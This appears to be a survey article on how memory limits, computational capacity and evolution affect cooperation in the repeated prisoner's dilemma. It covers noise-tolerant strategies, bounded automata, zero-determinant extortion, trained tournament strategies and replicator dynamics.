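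**Win-stay, lose-shift**, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Suppose two players use this strategy, and A defects by mistake while B cooperates. A earns 5, so it defects again, and B earns 0, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Each player must remember its own last move and what it earned, but it doesn't have to see what the opponent did.

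With the present payoffs, however, this strategy barely deters a constant defector. It alternates between cooperating and defecting against such an opponent, so the defector earns 5 and 1 by turns. That averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. If the match has any chance of ending after each round, the defector benefits from earning the 5 before the 1, and defecting becomes the better choice.

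A longer punishment solves this problem. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, describe a family of "all-or-none" strategies, which cooperate only if each of the last k rounds ended with all players cooperating or all players defecting. With two players and k = 1, this is win-stay, lose-shift. With k = 2, two rounds of mutual defection follow each lone defection, and cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.62, but the strategy must remember two rounds of play.

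**Contrite tit for tat** tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only when the player is in good standing and the opponent is not. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates in the next round and stays in good standing. A cooperates in that round, which restores its standing, and both cooperate from then on. The strategy must store both players' standing, which takes two bits.

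The table shows what each strategy earns per round against a copy of itself in a very long match where 1% of moves are errors. Two players who always tried to cooperate would earn 2.99 each.

| Strategy | What it must remember | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Whether the other has ever defected | 1.03 |
| Tit for tat | The other's last move | 2.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Its own last move and payoff | 2.95 |
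| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | The other's last move | 2.97 |
| Contrite tit for tat | Whether each player is in good standing | 2.98 |

One or two bits are thus enough to recover nearly everything that tit for tat loses to errors. Which repair works best depends on the other strategies being played. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found that the generous version did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, and that the contrite version did even better once the others had adapted. When they added errors to play among the strategies from the second tournament, both versions did well, but win-stay, lose-shift did not.

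Win-stay, lose-shift's more important advantage over the long run is that it keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading. If it defects by accident against one, it earns 5 and goes on defecting. Generous tit for tat can't keep unconditional cooperators out, and as their numbers increase, defectors can invade. Maynard Smith and Price's retaliators couldn't keep out mice either.

### Hidden moves, many partners and larger groups

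All these strategies depend on information about the last round, which can be wrong or missing. Contrite tit for tat can recover from an accidental defection that both players recognise. But if B wrongly thinks that A defected, A has no reason to be contrite, so it treats B's retaliation as unjustified and retaliates in turn. Generous tit for tat does better in this case because it can forgive without knowing who was at fault.

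Missed defections weaken the threat of retaliation. Suppose a player using grim trigger notices each defection with probability d. The same comparison as before shows that cooperation requires δ to be at least 1/(1 + d). This threshold is 1/2 if the player notices every defection, 2/3 if it notices half of them, and about 0.91 if it notices one in ten. More frequent meetings or better monitoring would help, but a better memory wouldn't, because the player can't remember a defection it never noticed.

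A tit-for-tat player with many partners needs one bit of memory for each partner and must be able to tell them apart. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes a simulation in which tit-for-tat players sometimes forgot what a partner had last done. Tit for tat did well when players had perfect memory but lost its dominance when they sometimes forgot. Populations then ended up cooperating about half the time or not at all.

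Agents need less memory of their own if they share information. Axelrod describes a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which everyone can see how often each player has cooperated, and players help only those whose record is good enough. Cooperation can last in this model even if no two players ever meet twice, but something other than each player's own memory has to keep the record and make it available.

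Groups of more than two raise a different difficulty, because a player can't withhold cooperation from one member without also hurting the others. Stewart and Plotkin study a game in which each of n players can pay a cost C to produce a benefit B, which all the players share equally. A player that stops contributing saves C and loses only its share of that benefit, B/n. If C is 1 and B is 1.5, it gains 0.25 in a group of two and 0.85 in a group of ten. Stewart and Plotkin found that as groups get larger, a smaller share of strategies can sustain cooperation against every possible invader, and a larger share can sustain defection.

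The memory needed for an equilibrium needn't grow much with group size. Hilbe and colleagues show that all-or-none strategies work in groups of any size if players remember enough rounds, even against opponents with a longer memory. In the example with a B of 1.5, one round of memory is enough for two players and two rounds for any larger group, if the game goes on indefinitely.

Errors are the greater obstacle. Under an all-or-none strategy with k = 2, a single slip by any player stops the group from cooperating for two rounds. If each player slips in 1% of rounds, a group of ten tries to cooperate about 82% of the time and a group of a hundred only about 13% of the time. The strategy is still an equilibrium in the larger group, but it produces little cooperation.

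### Whether longer memory helps

One round of memory is often enough, but a longer memory could make cooperation possible where the gains from it are small. Hilbe and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. An all-or-none strategy that remembers k rounds can sustain cooperation if b/c is at least (k + 1)/k. This ratio must be at least 2 with one round of memory, 1.5 with two and about 1.33 with three. When it is at least 2, win-stay, lose-shift already works, so a longer memory is unnecessary.

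Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, with errors in 1% of moves, to see whether others could do as well. Only 11 were fully cooperative equilibria. All of them behaved like all-or-none strategies, though some delayed the punishment by a round. Another 15 equilibria led to mutual defection, so a longer memory doesn't by itself lead players to cooperate.

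Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations in which players imitated successful strategies. Players who remembered two rounds began to cooperate much more once the benefit passed 1.5 times the cost, while for players who remembered one round, the benefit had to be about twice the cost. The advantage of the longer memory nearly disappeared when players remembered how often each side had cooperated but not in which rounds. Players using an all-or-none strategy need to know whether both sides acted alike in each round, which they can't tell from totals.

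Glynatsi and colleagues found a similar pattern in strategies that react only to the opponent's last n moves. For strategies that only count defections, they derived a limit on forgiveness in a game that goes on indefinitely. Each defection in memory must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. If the benefit is twice the cost and the player remembers two rounds, it may cooperate with a probability of at most 75% after one defection and 50% after two. These strategies sustain cooperation even against opponents with a longer memory. In simulations, longer memory led to more cooperation, but the increase was again much smaller among players that only counted defections.

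Stewart and Plotkin offer a different explanation of why memory helps. They found that cooperative strategies with a short memory can be robust against every invader, including those that remember more. With a longer memory, a larger share of the possible cooperative strategies is robust, because more of them punish rare defectors effectively, so random variation is more likely to produce a robust one. In terms of the three questions, longer memory helps with discovery more than with existence.

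They also let memory length evolve in a population of ten, with the benefit of cooperation only 1.2 times its cost. When players met in pairs, memory grew longer and cooperation increased with it. When all ten played one game together, memory rose only to about two rounds over 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation. If memory carried a cost, it settled at an intermediate length in small games.

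Longer memory doesn't always benefit the player that has it. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) studied interactions between players whose sets of strategies differed in complexity and in the memory they required. Players with the more complex set often did worse than those with the simpler one, yet everyone did best when all used the complex set. Choosing how much memory to use can therefore be a social dilemma.

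## What limited capacity changes: running a strategy and computing one

Extra memory can also help a player cheat. If both players know how many rounds a game will last, a player that can count the rounds can defect in the last one, when the other can no longer respond. A player that can't count that far has to defect too early or not at all. Under other assumptions, limited capacity destroys cooperation instead. Memory is only one kind of capacity, since a strategy that is easy to run may be very hard to work out.

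### Too few states to count the rounds

Suppose two grim trigger players play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. Each earns 3 a round, or 300 in total. A player that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects earns 302. Since both players would therefore defect in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. If players can use any strategy, every equilibrium leads to constant defection.

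In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman remarks that the number of strategies available to players in this game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. He asks what happens if players can use only finite automata with a limited number of states.

Against grim trigger, an automaton needs 100 states to defect only in round 100. As long as grim trigger cooperates, the automaton receives the same input every round, so only its state can distinguish one round from another. With fewer than 100 states, it must return to an earlier state by round 100 and then repeat the same loop of moves. If it defects in round 100, it must therefore also have defected earlier.

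An automaton with 99 states can therefore delay its first defection only until round 99. It then earns 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, the same as by cooperating throughout. With 98 states, the most it can earn by defecting is 298. If neither player can have more than 99 states, two grim trigger players are in equilibrium, and backward induction cannot start.

Tit for tat is less secure here because it forgives. An automaton with only 50 states can cycle through them twice, defecting in rounds 50 and 100. The first defection loses it a net one point, because tit for tat retaliates in round 51, but the second gains it two, for a total of 301 instead of the 300 it would get by always cooperating. If defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5, the total would be 299, and always cooperating would be better.

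Neyman's theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also covers much larger automata. For any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, if both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. With k at 10, there is an equilibrium in which the players average at least 2.9 a round even if they have as many as T^10 states, far more than they need to count the rounds.

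The equilibrium works by filling the memory that these larger automata would otherwise use to count the rounds. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* slides outline a 1994 proof of this kind by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, called its business card, and a few more rounds even out the scores. The players then cooperate, but at intervals each has to play back a combination of the two cards, and any mistake leads to permanent defection. An automaton must be in a different state for each card it might have received, so a card of 20 moves takes up about a million states, which leaves too few for counting. Neyman's version also has an opening sequence, which Rubinstein (2021) describes as "a password to heaven" in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*.

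Neyman extended the result to other two-player games in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998). He considers a series of games in which the nth game lasts at least n rounds and the limit on each player's automaton is at least n states. As n increases, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full set that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, provided the limit on one of the two automata grows more slowly than exponentially in n. If both limits grow exponentially with the number of rounds, and at a fast enough rate, they have no effect, and the prisoner's dilemma again leads to constant defection. For 100 rounds, an automaton with a separate state for every possible record of the opponent's moves would have 2^100 − 1 states, or about 10^30.

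A computer program can count much more compactly than an automaton, since it can store the number 100 in seven bits. A similar result still holds if the limit applies to the length of the program. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) cites a 2005 proof by Lacote that players in games of fixed length can sustain cooperation if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy is substantially shorter than the number of rounds.

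The theorem is less convincing as an explanation of why real agents cooperate, because people can count to a hundred and don't begin by exchanging passwords. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that noise will destroy cooperation achieved by exhausting a machine's capacity, since one wrong move looks like a failure to remember the pattern. Automata that are too small to count don't need a password, but if they use grim trigger, a single error still ends their cooperation.

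### When every state has a cost

Neyman's players have a fixed number of states and gain nothing by using fewer. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986) studies a game that never ends, in which players can have as many states as they like. They care first about their average payoff, and if two automata earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states.

This preference is enough to stop tit for tat from being an equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so neither ever enters its defecting state. One of them can drop that state and become a one-state automaton that always cooperates and still earns 3 a round. But then nothing deters the other player from switching to constant defection and earning 5. The cooperator then earns 0 and does better to defect as well. Grim trigger fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the loss of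 unused states to the way institutions and human abilities decay if people don't use them regularly. Maynard Smith and Price's retaliators have a similar weakness.

Rubinstein's solution requires that neither player can, at any point in the game, switch to an automaton that earns more or to a smaller one that earns the same. He proves that players who meet this condition eventually repeat a cycle in which both change their moves at the same time. If only one of them changed, the other could save a state by using that change as its cue. A cycle can therefore contain only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or only rounds in which one player cooperates and the other defects. A cycle of the first kind cannot meet the condition if it includes any cooperation. The players have no states outside the cycle to punish with, so a defection can only shift the opponent to another point in the cycle,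 and a player can always find a defection that raises its payoff.

That leaves constant defection and taking turns. A turn-taking automaton has two states, which Rubinstein later called Take and Give. In Take, it defects until the other player cooperates, then moves to Give. In Give, it cooperates once and returns to Take. If one player starts in Take and the other in Give, each alternates between earning 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 a round. The players can keep the threat to defect until the other cooperates because Take, the state that carries it out, is one they use every second round. Full cooperation would earn each player 3 a round, so the tiny penalty on states lowers each player's payoff by half a point a round.

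Full cooperation becomes possible again if players choose their automata at the start and can't discard states later. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analysed this version in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. The players begin by defecting, which puts their punishment states to use, and then cooperate for good. If either defects later, the other returns to the beginning and punishes again. With the payoffs used here, the opening must last two rounds. After a one-round opening, a constant defector would earn 1 and 5 alternately, averaging 3, the same as cooperating but with fewer states. After a two-round opening, it would average only 7/3. Three states are enough for full cooperation. In the 1986 model, players would drop the two opening states as soon as they had used them.

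Rubinstein and Abreu found that even this version excludes many of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows. The average payoffs must come either from a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection or from a mixture of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. This rules out the earlier example, in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates every second round, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

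In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) trace this restriction to the assumptions that a player would adopt an enormously larger automaton for the slightest gain, and that each player uses one automaton instead of choosing among several at random. They prove that if each state reduces a player's payoff by a small but real amount and players can randomise, nearly all the folk theorem's outcomes return. Their players use some states for two purposes and choose at random which ones. An opponent could exploit those states, but searching for them would require so many extra states that the reduction in payoff would exceed the gain. Play also has to begin with a punishment phase, because players would otherwise drop the states needed for punishment.

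An evolutionary simulation supports the concern about unused states. Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, used a genetic algorithm, which copies and recombines the more successful strategies, to evolve automata for a game of fixed length. The population defected often at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho subtracted points according to an automaton's size, but it survived when he instead subtracted points for each change of state. This fits Rubinstein's argument, because two automata that cooperate steadily rarely change state, and under the second rule they lose no points for punishment states they aren't using.

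Neyman and Rubinstein reach opposite conclusions mainly because Neyman limits the number of states and Rubinstein penalizes each one; the length of the game matters less. In an endless game with a limit of two or more states and no penalty, grim trigger still sustains cooperation. In the 100-round game with a limit of 99 states, even a tiny penalty would lead grim trigger players to drop their defecting states, and cooperation would then break down. Neyman's assumption seems closer to the situation of most software, where keeping a few unused lines of code takes almost no resources, and Rubinstein's to that of an organism that has to feed the tissue behind an ability it never uses.

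### Finding an equilibrium in the first place

These models leave out the effort of choosing a strategy. Rubinstein says he deals only with the effort of operating rules of behaviour, not of computing the best ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the omission hardly matters, because grim trigger is easy to think of. But in a game where each player has hundreds of possible moves and none is obviously the cooperative one, somebody has to calculate an equilibrium.

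No one knows an efficient method that always finds an equilibrium when two players play a game only once. Repetition makes the problem easier. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives a method for two-player repeated games that takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

The method follows the logic of the folk theorem. It first calculates the payoff each player can guarantee itself and how the other player can hold it to that payoff. With two players, this is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and standard methods solve such contests quickly. The method then needs a repeating sequence of moves that gives each player at least its guaranteed payoff, and a rule that punishes any departure from the sequence.

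*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) extends the method to games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face. Its algorithm closely approximates an equilibrium with egalitarian payoffs, which maximize the smaller of the two players' gains over the amounts they are guaranteed. If both players can gain from cooperating, this equilibrium is cooperative, and in the prisoner's dilemma it has both players cooperate constantly.

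A third player makes the general problem much harder. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, begin by showing that it can be hard to work out how severely two players can punish a third. In their example, two players each secretly pick a point on a network and one of three colours for it. The third player picks one of the two and guesses that player's point. The third player wins if the guess is correct or if the two colours conflict, meaning that neighbouring points have the same colour or the same point has two different colours.

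If the network has a valid three-colouring, the two players can follow it and pick points at random, and the third player wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of points. If it doesn't, the third player can always win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). For a network of ten points, the probabilities are 10% and at least 10.3%. To find the worst punishment, the players would have to know whether the network has a valid colouring, and no known method can determine this efficiently for every large network.

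A milder punishment might be enough, so this doesn't settle whether equilibria are hard to find. Borgs and colleagues' main proof shows that they are. It adds a third player, called the kibitzer, to any two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the original players and an alternative move. If that move would have earned the player more in the original game, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. All other payoffs are zero.

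The payoffs in each round add up to zero, and no player has to accept less than zero on average, so in equilibrium all three must average zero. But the kibitzer can earn more than zero whenever one of the other two players has a better move available, so those two must play an equilibrium of the original one-shot game. An efficient method for finding equilibria in three-player repeated games would therefore also find them in two-player one-shot games, for which no efficient method is known. The same holds for approximate equilibria.

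Borgs and colleagues conclude that for any efficient learning method meant to work in every game with three or more players, there are some games in which a player whose opponents all use it will do better with a different one.

These results concern the hardest cases, and the kibitzer game is an odd test of cooperation because its players have nothing to gain jointly, though Borgs and colleagues note that a larger version leaves room for joint gains. In many other games with a large number of players, efficient methods can find approximate equilibria. This is true when there are few moves to choose from and a player's payoff depends only on how many of the others make each move, as in the game where players contribute to a shared benefit. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) also gives an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria with any number of players, if they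 move in turn instead of simultaneously.

*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) accepts the proof by Borgs and colleagues but disputes the conclusion. Borgs and colleagues require an equilibrium that holds even against a player with unlimited computing power. Halpern and colleagues argue that if efficient computation matters because real players have limited computing power, the same limit should apply to a player considering cheating. They also let players remember private information, such as the results of coin tosses, from earlier rounds. With these two changes, and assuming that secure public-key encryption exists, they show how to find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

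Their strategy has three stages. The players first repeat an agreed sequence of moves. If one of them departs from it, the others use encryption to agree on a secret number. They have no separate channel for messages, so they send the encrypted information through their moves, which the cheater can see. Finally, they use the secret number to generate coordinated moves that look random to the cheater. This punishment is at least as severe as any they could impose with independent random moves, and a standard method can compute it quickly.

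A player with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and predict the punishment, so here, as in Neyman's theorem, a limit on the players helps sustain the equilibrium. The encryption makes an equilibrium easier to compute but the strategy harder to run, because players must be able to carry out an encryption scheme, which requires much more of them than tit for tat does.

These results suggest that the existence of cooperative equilibria depends less on an agent's total capacity than on whether it can keep a punishment it hardly ever uses. If it can, two or three states are enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Finding a cooperative equilibrium is also easy for two players if a computer has the full table of payoffs and gives both of them their strategies. Two agents that calculate separately could arrive at different equilibria unless they share a rule for choosing one, such as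 egalitarian payoffs. Agents that don't know the payoffs can't do the calculation and have to rely on experience.

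## Simple agents facing cleverer ones

Suppose a group of simple agents has settled into cooperation, and a newcomer arrives that can work out exactly which rule each of them follows. If they cooperate unconditionally, the newcomer can defect in every round, earning 5 points each time while its partners earn nothing. It can gain much less against tit for tat, which answers each defection by defecting in the next round. A player gains 5 points on its opponent when it defects and the opponent cooperates, so it can finish ahead only by defecting more often. Only a defection in the last round goes unanswered by tit for tat, so an opponent can defect at most one more time than tit for tat does. No opponent, however clever, can therefore finish a match more than 5 points ahead of it.

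This bound limits the gap between the two scores, but both can still be low. A constant defector finishes a 200-round match with 204 points to tit for tat's 199, when each could have had 600 if both had cooperated throughout. But a newcomer that wants a high score for itself and expects enough further rounds does best to cooperate with tit for tat. Errors weaken the bound, because the opponent can gain another 5 points each time tit for tat mistakenly cooperates instead of retaliating.

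### Extortion with one round of memory

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can force an unequal division on an opponent that is free to respond as it likes. Game theorists had generally assumed this was impossible. These "zero-determinant" strategies need only a memory of the previous round and a source of random numbers. In a long match, each fixes a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does.

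Some of these strategies set the opponent's average score. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 75% after mutual cooperation, 25% after only the opponent defected, 50% after only the player defected, and 25% after mutual defection. Its opponent then averages exactly 2 points a round, whatever the opponent does. A player can use such strategies to hold its opponent to any average from 1 to 3, but it can't fix its own average.

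Other zero-determinant strategies extort. Call the amount by which a player's payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, its surplus. An extorter with a factor of 3 makes sure that its own average surplus is three times its opponent's. One such strategy works as follows:

| Last round | Extorter's surplus minus three times the opponent's | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
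| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 22/26 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 13/26 (50%) |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that such strategies work. Count a cooperative move by the extorter as 1 and a defection as 0. The expected change in this number from each round to the next is the middle column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, its expected value falls from 1 to 22/26. Since the number stays between 0 and 1, the changes must average zero over a long match. The middle column must therefore average zero, so the extorter's average surplus is three times the opponent's. The opponent's moves affect how often each row occurs, but they can't change this ratio.

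An opponent that always defects ends up earning 1 a round, and so does the extorter. The opponent does best by cooperating in every round. The extorter then cooperates in an average of 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent earns about 1.91 a round and the extorter about 3.73. Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that improved its score in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 a round, while the extorter earned 3.94.

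Press and Dyson prove that against a player that remembers only the last round, an opponent with a longer memory can do no better than it could by remembering one round. Skill at raising its own score doesn't protect the opponent either, because that skill leads it to accept the unequal division.

Being able to model the other player might help. An opponent that recognises extortion, and thinks the extorter might change its strategy, can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But refusing achieves nothing if the extorter's strategy is fixed.

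Experiments with people fit this analysis. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. Extortion earned more than generosity when the match was long and people knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. People who know they are playing a program have less reason to hope that refusing to cooperate will change its behaviour.

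### Why extorters don't take over

Extortion fails against a rule that doesn't yield, such as tit for tat. The extorter holds its surplus, the amount by which its average payoff exceeds 1, at three times its opponent's. But tit for tat and its opponent average the same payoff over a long match, so both surpluses must be zero and each player earns 1 a round. In a group of tit-for-tat players, the extorter earns 1 a round while the others earn 3 from one another, so it would do better to adopt their rule.

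Two extorters also hold each other to a payoff of 1. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) considered whether such players could avoid this by recognising their own kind. They expected any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract it.

Even successful extortion is not an equilibrium, because once the opponent cooperates unconditionally, the extorter could earn 5 a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting. The opponent would then have no reason to keep cooperating.

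Hilbe and colleagues simulated players who copied successful strategies and found that extorters persisted only in very small populations, of up to about ten players, where outscoring the others matters more than getting a high score. In larger populations, extorters could help displace defectors, but more cooperative strategies then replaced the extorters.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that generous strategies can displace extorters in all but the smallest populations. A generous zero-determinant strategy cooperates fully with a cooperative partner. If the partner defects, both earn less than they would from mutual cooperation, and the generous player loses more. But in a population of 100, natural selection can favour a rival strategy if the partner loses less than 0.51 points for every point the generous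 player loses.

### Outguessing a simpler opponent

In the prisoner's dilemma, even the simplest agent can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 per round by defecting. In other conflicts, an agent is safe only if its opponent can't predict its moves. In matching pennies, for instance, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as are the contests that determine how severely two players can punish each other in a repeated game.

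Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger than its opponent an automaton must be to gain a lasting advantage in a zero-sum game. A large enough automaton can test its opponent until it identifies which automaton it is facing, and from then on it can win every round of matching pennies. But it must allow for every automaton the opponent might be using, and there are about 10^23 ways to build one with only ten states. Neyman describes a method based on random guesses that needs fewer states, but the larger automaton's size must still grow slightly faster than 2^n, where n is the number of states in the smaller one.

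Ben-Porath's main theorem is that if the larger automaton's size grows more slowly than exponentially with the smaller one's, its advantage disappears as both become large. The smaller player can defend itself by choosing a sequence of n moves at random before the match and repeating it for ever.

Suppose the smaller automaton has 1,000 states and the larger one has a million. The smaller player tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds the results into its automaton. Whatever state the larger automaton is in when the sequence starts, the probability that it guesses at least 600 of the 1,000 moves correctly is at most about two in a billion. Across all million possible starting states, the chance that it ever wins at least 60% of the rounds in a pass through the sequence is at most about 0.2%.

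Ben-Porath's theorem implies that in games where both players can gain, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full set that the folk theorem allows, including cooperative ones, as the two automata grow and neither is exponentially larger than the other. A moderate difference in size therefore doesn't rule out a cooperative equilibrium. However, Ben-Porath assumes that each player can consider every strategy within its size limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent stuck with a predictable rule.

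It also does not cover an opponent with no limits. Gilboa and Samet (1989) proved in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* that in a repeated zero-sum game, an unboundedly rational player can hold any finite automaton to its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself.

### When the simpler player gains

Outside zero-sum games, the more limited player can have the advantage. Gilboa and Samet consider a fully rational player facing one that can use only connected finite automata, which can get from any state to any other. Grim trigger is not connected, because it never leaves its defecting state. Against a connected automaton, the rational player can experiment without causing permanent damage, learn how the automaton works and then play the best reply. They show that the rational player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such automaton.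 The limited player can predict that the rational one will use this strategy and exploit that to "blackmail" it.

A four-state automaton for the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a simple agent could exploit a cleverer one. It defects until the opponent has cooperated three times in a row, cooperates once, then repeats. An opponent that always defects scores 1 point per round. It does better to cooperate three times and then defect when the automaton cooperates, which is its best reply. The opponent then scores 0, 0, 0 and 5, an average of 1.25, while the automaton scores 5, 5, 5 and 0, an average of 3.75. Even an opponent that understands this can't negotiate better terms, because the automaton can't respond to arguments or threats. If the automaton could change its rule, the opponent would have a reason to keep defecting until it did.

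Slow adaptation can have the same effect as a fixed rule. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them as two populations playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both evolved at the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The extorting hosts could last because they never played against other hosts.

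A fixed rule is an advantage only against an opponent that yields to it. If two of the four-state automata played each other, each would wait for the other to cooperate, and both would earn 1 per round forever, as two extorters do. If both sides can choose such rules, each also has a reason to commit first.

### What trained strategies learn to do

In Knight and colleagues' field of 272, the leading strategies, most of them trained, cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier tournament that shows more about how such strategies treat simpler ones. Harper and colleagues trained strategies of several kinds, including lookup tables, finite automata and small neural networks. For most of them, an algorithm repeatedly varied a set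 of candidates and kept those that scored highest against a large collection of opponents. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches, and repeated it 50,000 times.

Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The winner was a lookup table that chose each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, and it averaged 2.955 points per round. Tit for tat never won. The top strategies did not defect first, and they exploited only weaker opponents that had defected first.

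The trained strategies won few individual matches. The top-scoring lookup table beat about 48 of its 175 opponents, while a constant defector beat about 162 and an extorter with a factor of 4 beat about 151. None of the 15 strategies that won the most matches was among the 15 with the highest scores. Training for a high score did not produce extortion, though Harper and colleagues note that this may be because several of the training opponents retaliated harshly. The trained strategies also had the advantage of facing many of the opponents they had trained against.

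One trained strategy that remembers only the last round came tenth, with an average of 2.901, so the winner's extra information was worth only about 0.05 points a round. The simpler strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and about half the time after a round in which only its opponent defected. After defecting against a cooperator, it always defects again, so it keeps exploiting an opponent that doesn't retaliate.

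More elaborate analysis of the opponent helped when moves were subject to error. With errors in 5% of moves, DBS scored highest, averaging 2.573. DBS is a program hand-designed for such conditions, and it actively analyses its opponent. It took six times as long to run as one of the trained automata that finished just behind it. Without errors, DBS came 12th.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested whether such results depend on the choice of entrants. They ran about 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies, varying the length of matches and the rate of errors. In error-free tournaments with fixed-length matches, trained strategies took 10 of the top 15 places overall. In most kinds of tournament, the winner typically cooperated about as often as the average entrant. No strategy did well under all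 conditions, and defecting strategies did better when matches were short.

In the fixed-length tournaments, a strategy's rank correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with the share of the match it remembered, and more strongly (about 0.5) with how reliably it cooperated after mutual cooperation. Winners exploited some opponents, but less consistently than extorters do. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that extorters rank low because they try to exploit everyone and can't return to cooperation with strong opponents. They think that telling strong opponents from exploitable ones takes more than one round of memory.

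Even training that rewards outscoring the opponent can lead to a simple cooperative rule. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with two rounds of memory to score high and to outscore their opponents. The agents learned tit for tat with two exceptions. The strategy forgives an opponent's defection in the first round if it cooperated itself, and it cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection. The researchers tested it among seven well-known strategies and eight zero-determinant ones. It scored much higher than nearly all of them, and adding it raised the group's average score.

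## Whether evolution finds cooperation and keeps it

Most of the strategies described so far came from people or from training algorithms. Natural selection finds strategies without anyone directing the search. Agents that do well leave more copies, and some copies differ slightly. No agent has to understand the game or even change its behaviour during its life. If this process reliably leads to lasting cooperation, then neither finding cooperation nor keeping it requires intelligence.

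### How successful strategies spread

The usual model of selection is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. According to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, it is still the most widely used equation in the field. It describes a very large population whose members meet at random. If a share x of the population uses some strategy, that share changes at the rate

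x × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

In a population of imitators, a strategy's payoff measures how readily others copy it, so strategies that earn more than the average spread and those that earn less become rarer.

If a share x of a population cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defector earns more whatever x is, so cooperation dies out. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) traces this result to random matching, which makes cooperators and defectors equally likely to meet a cooperator.

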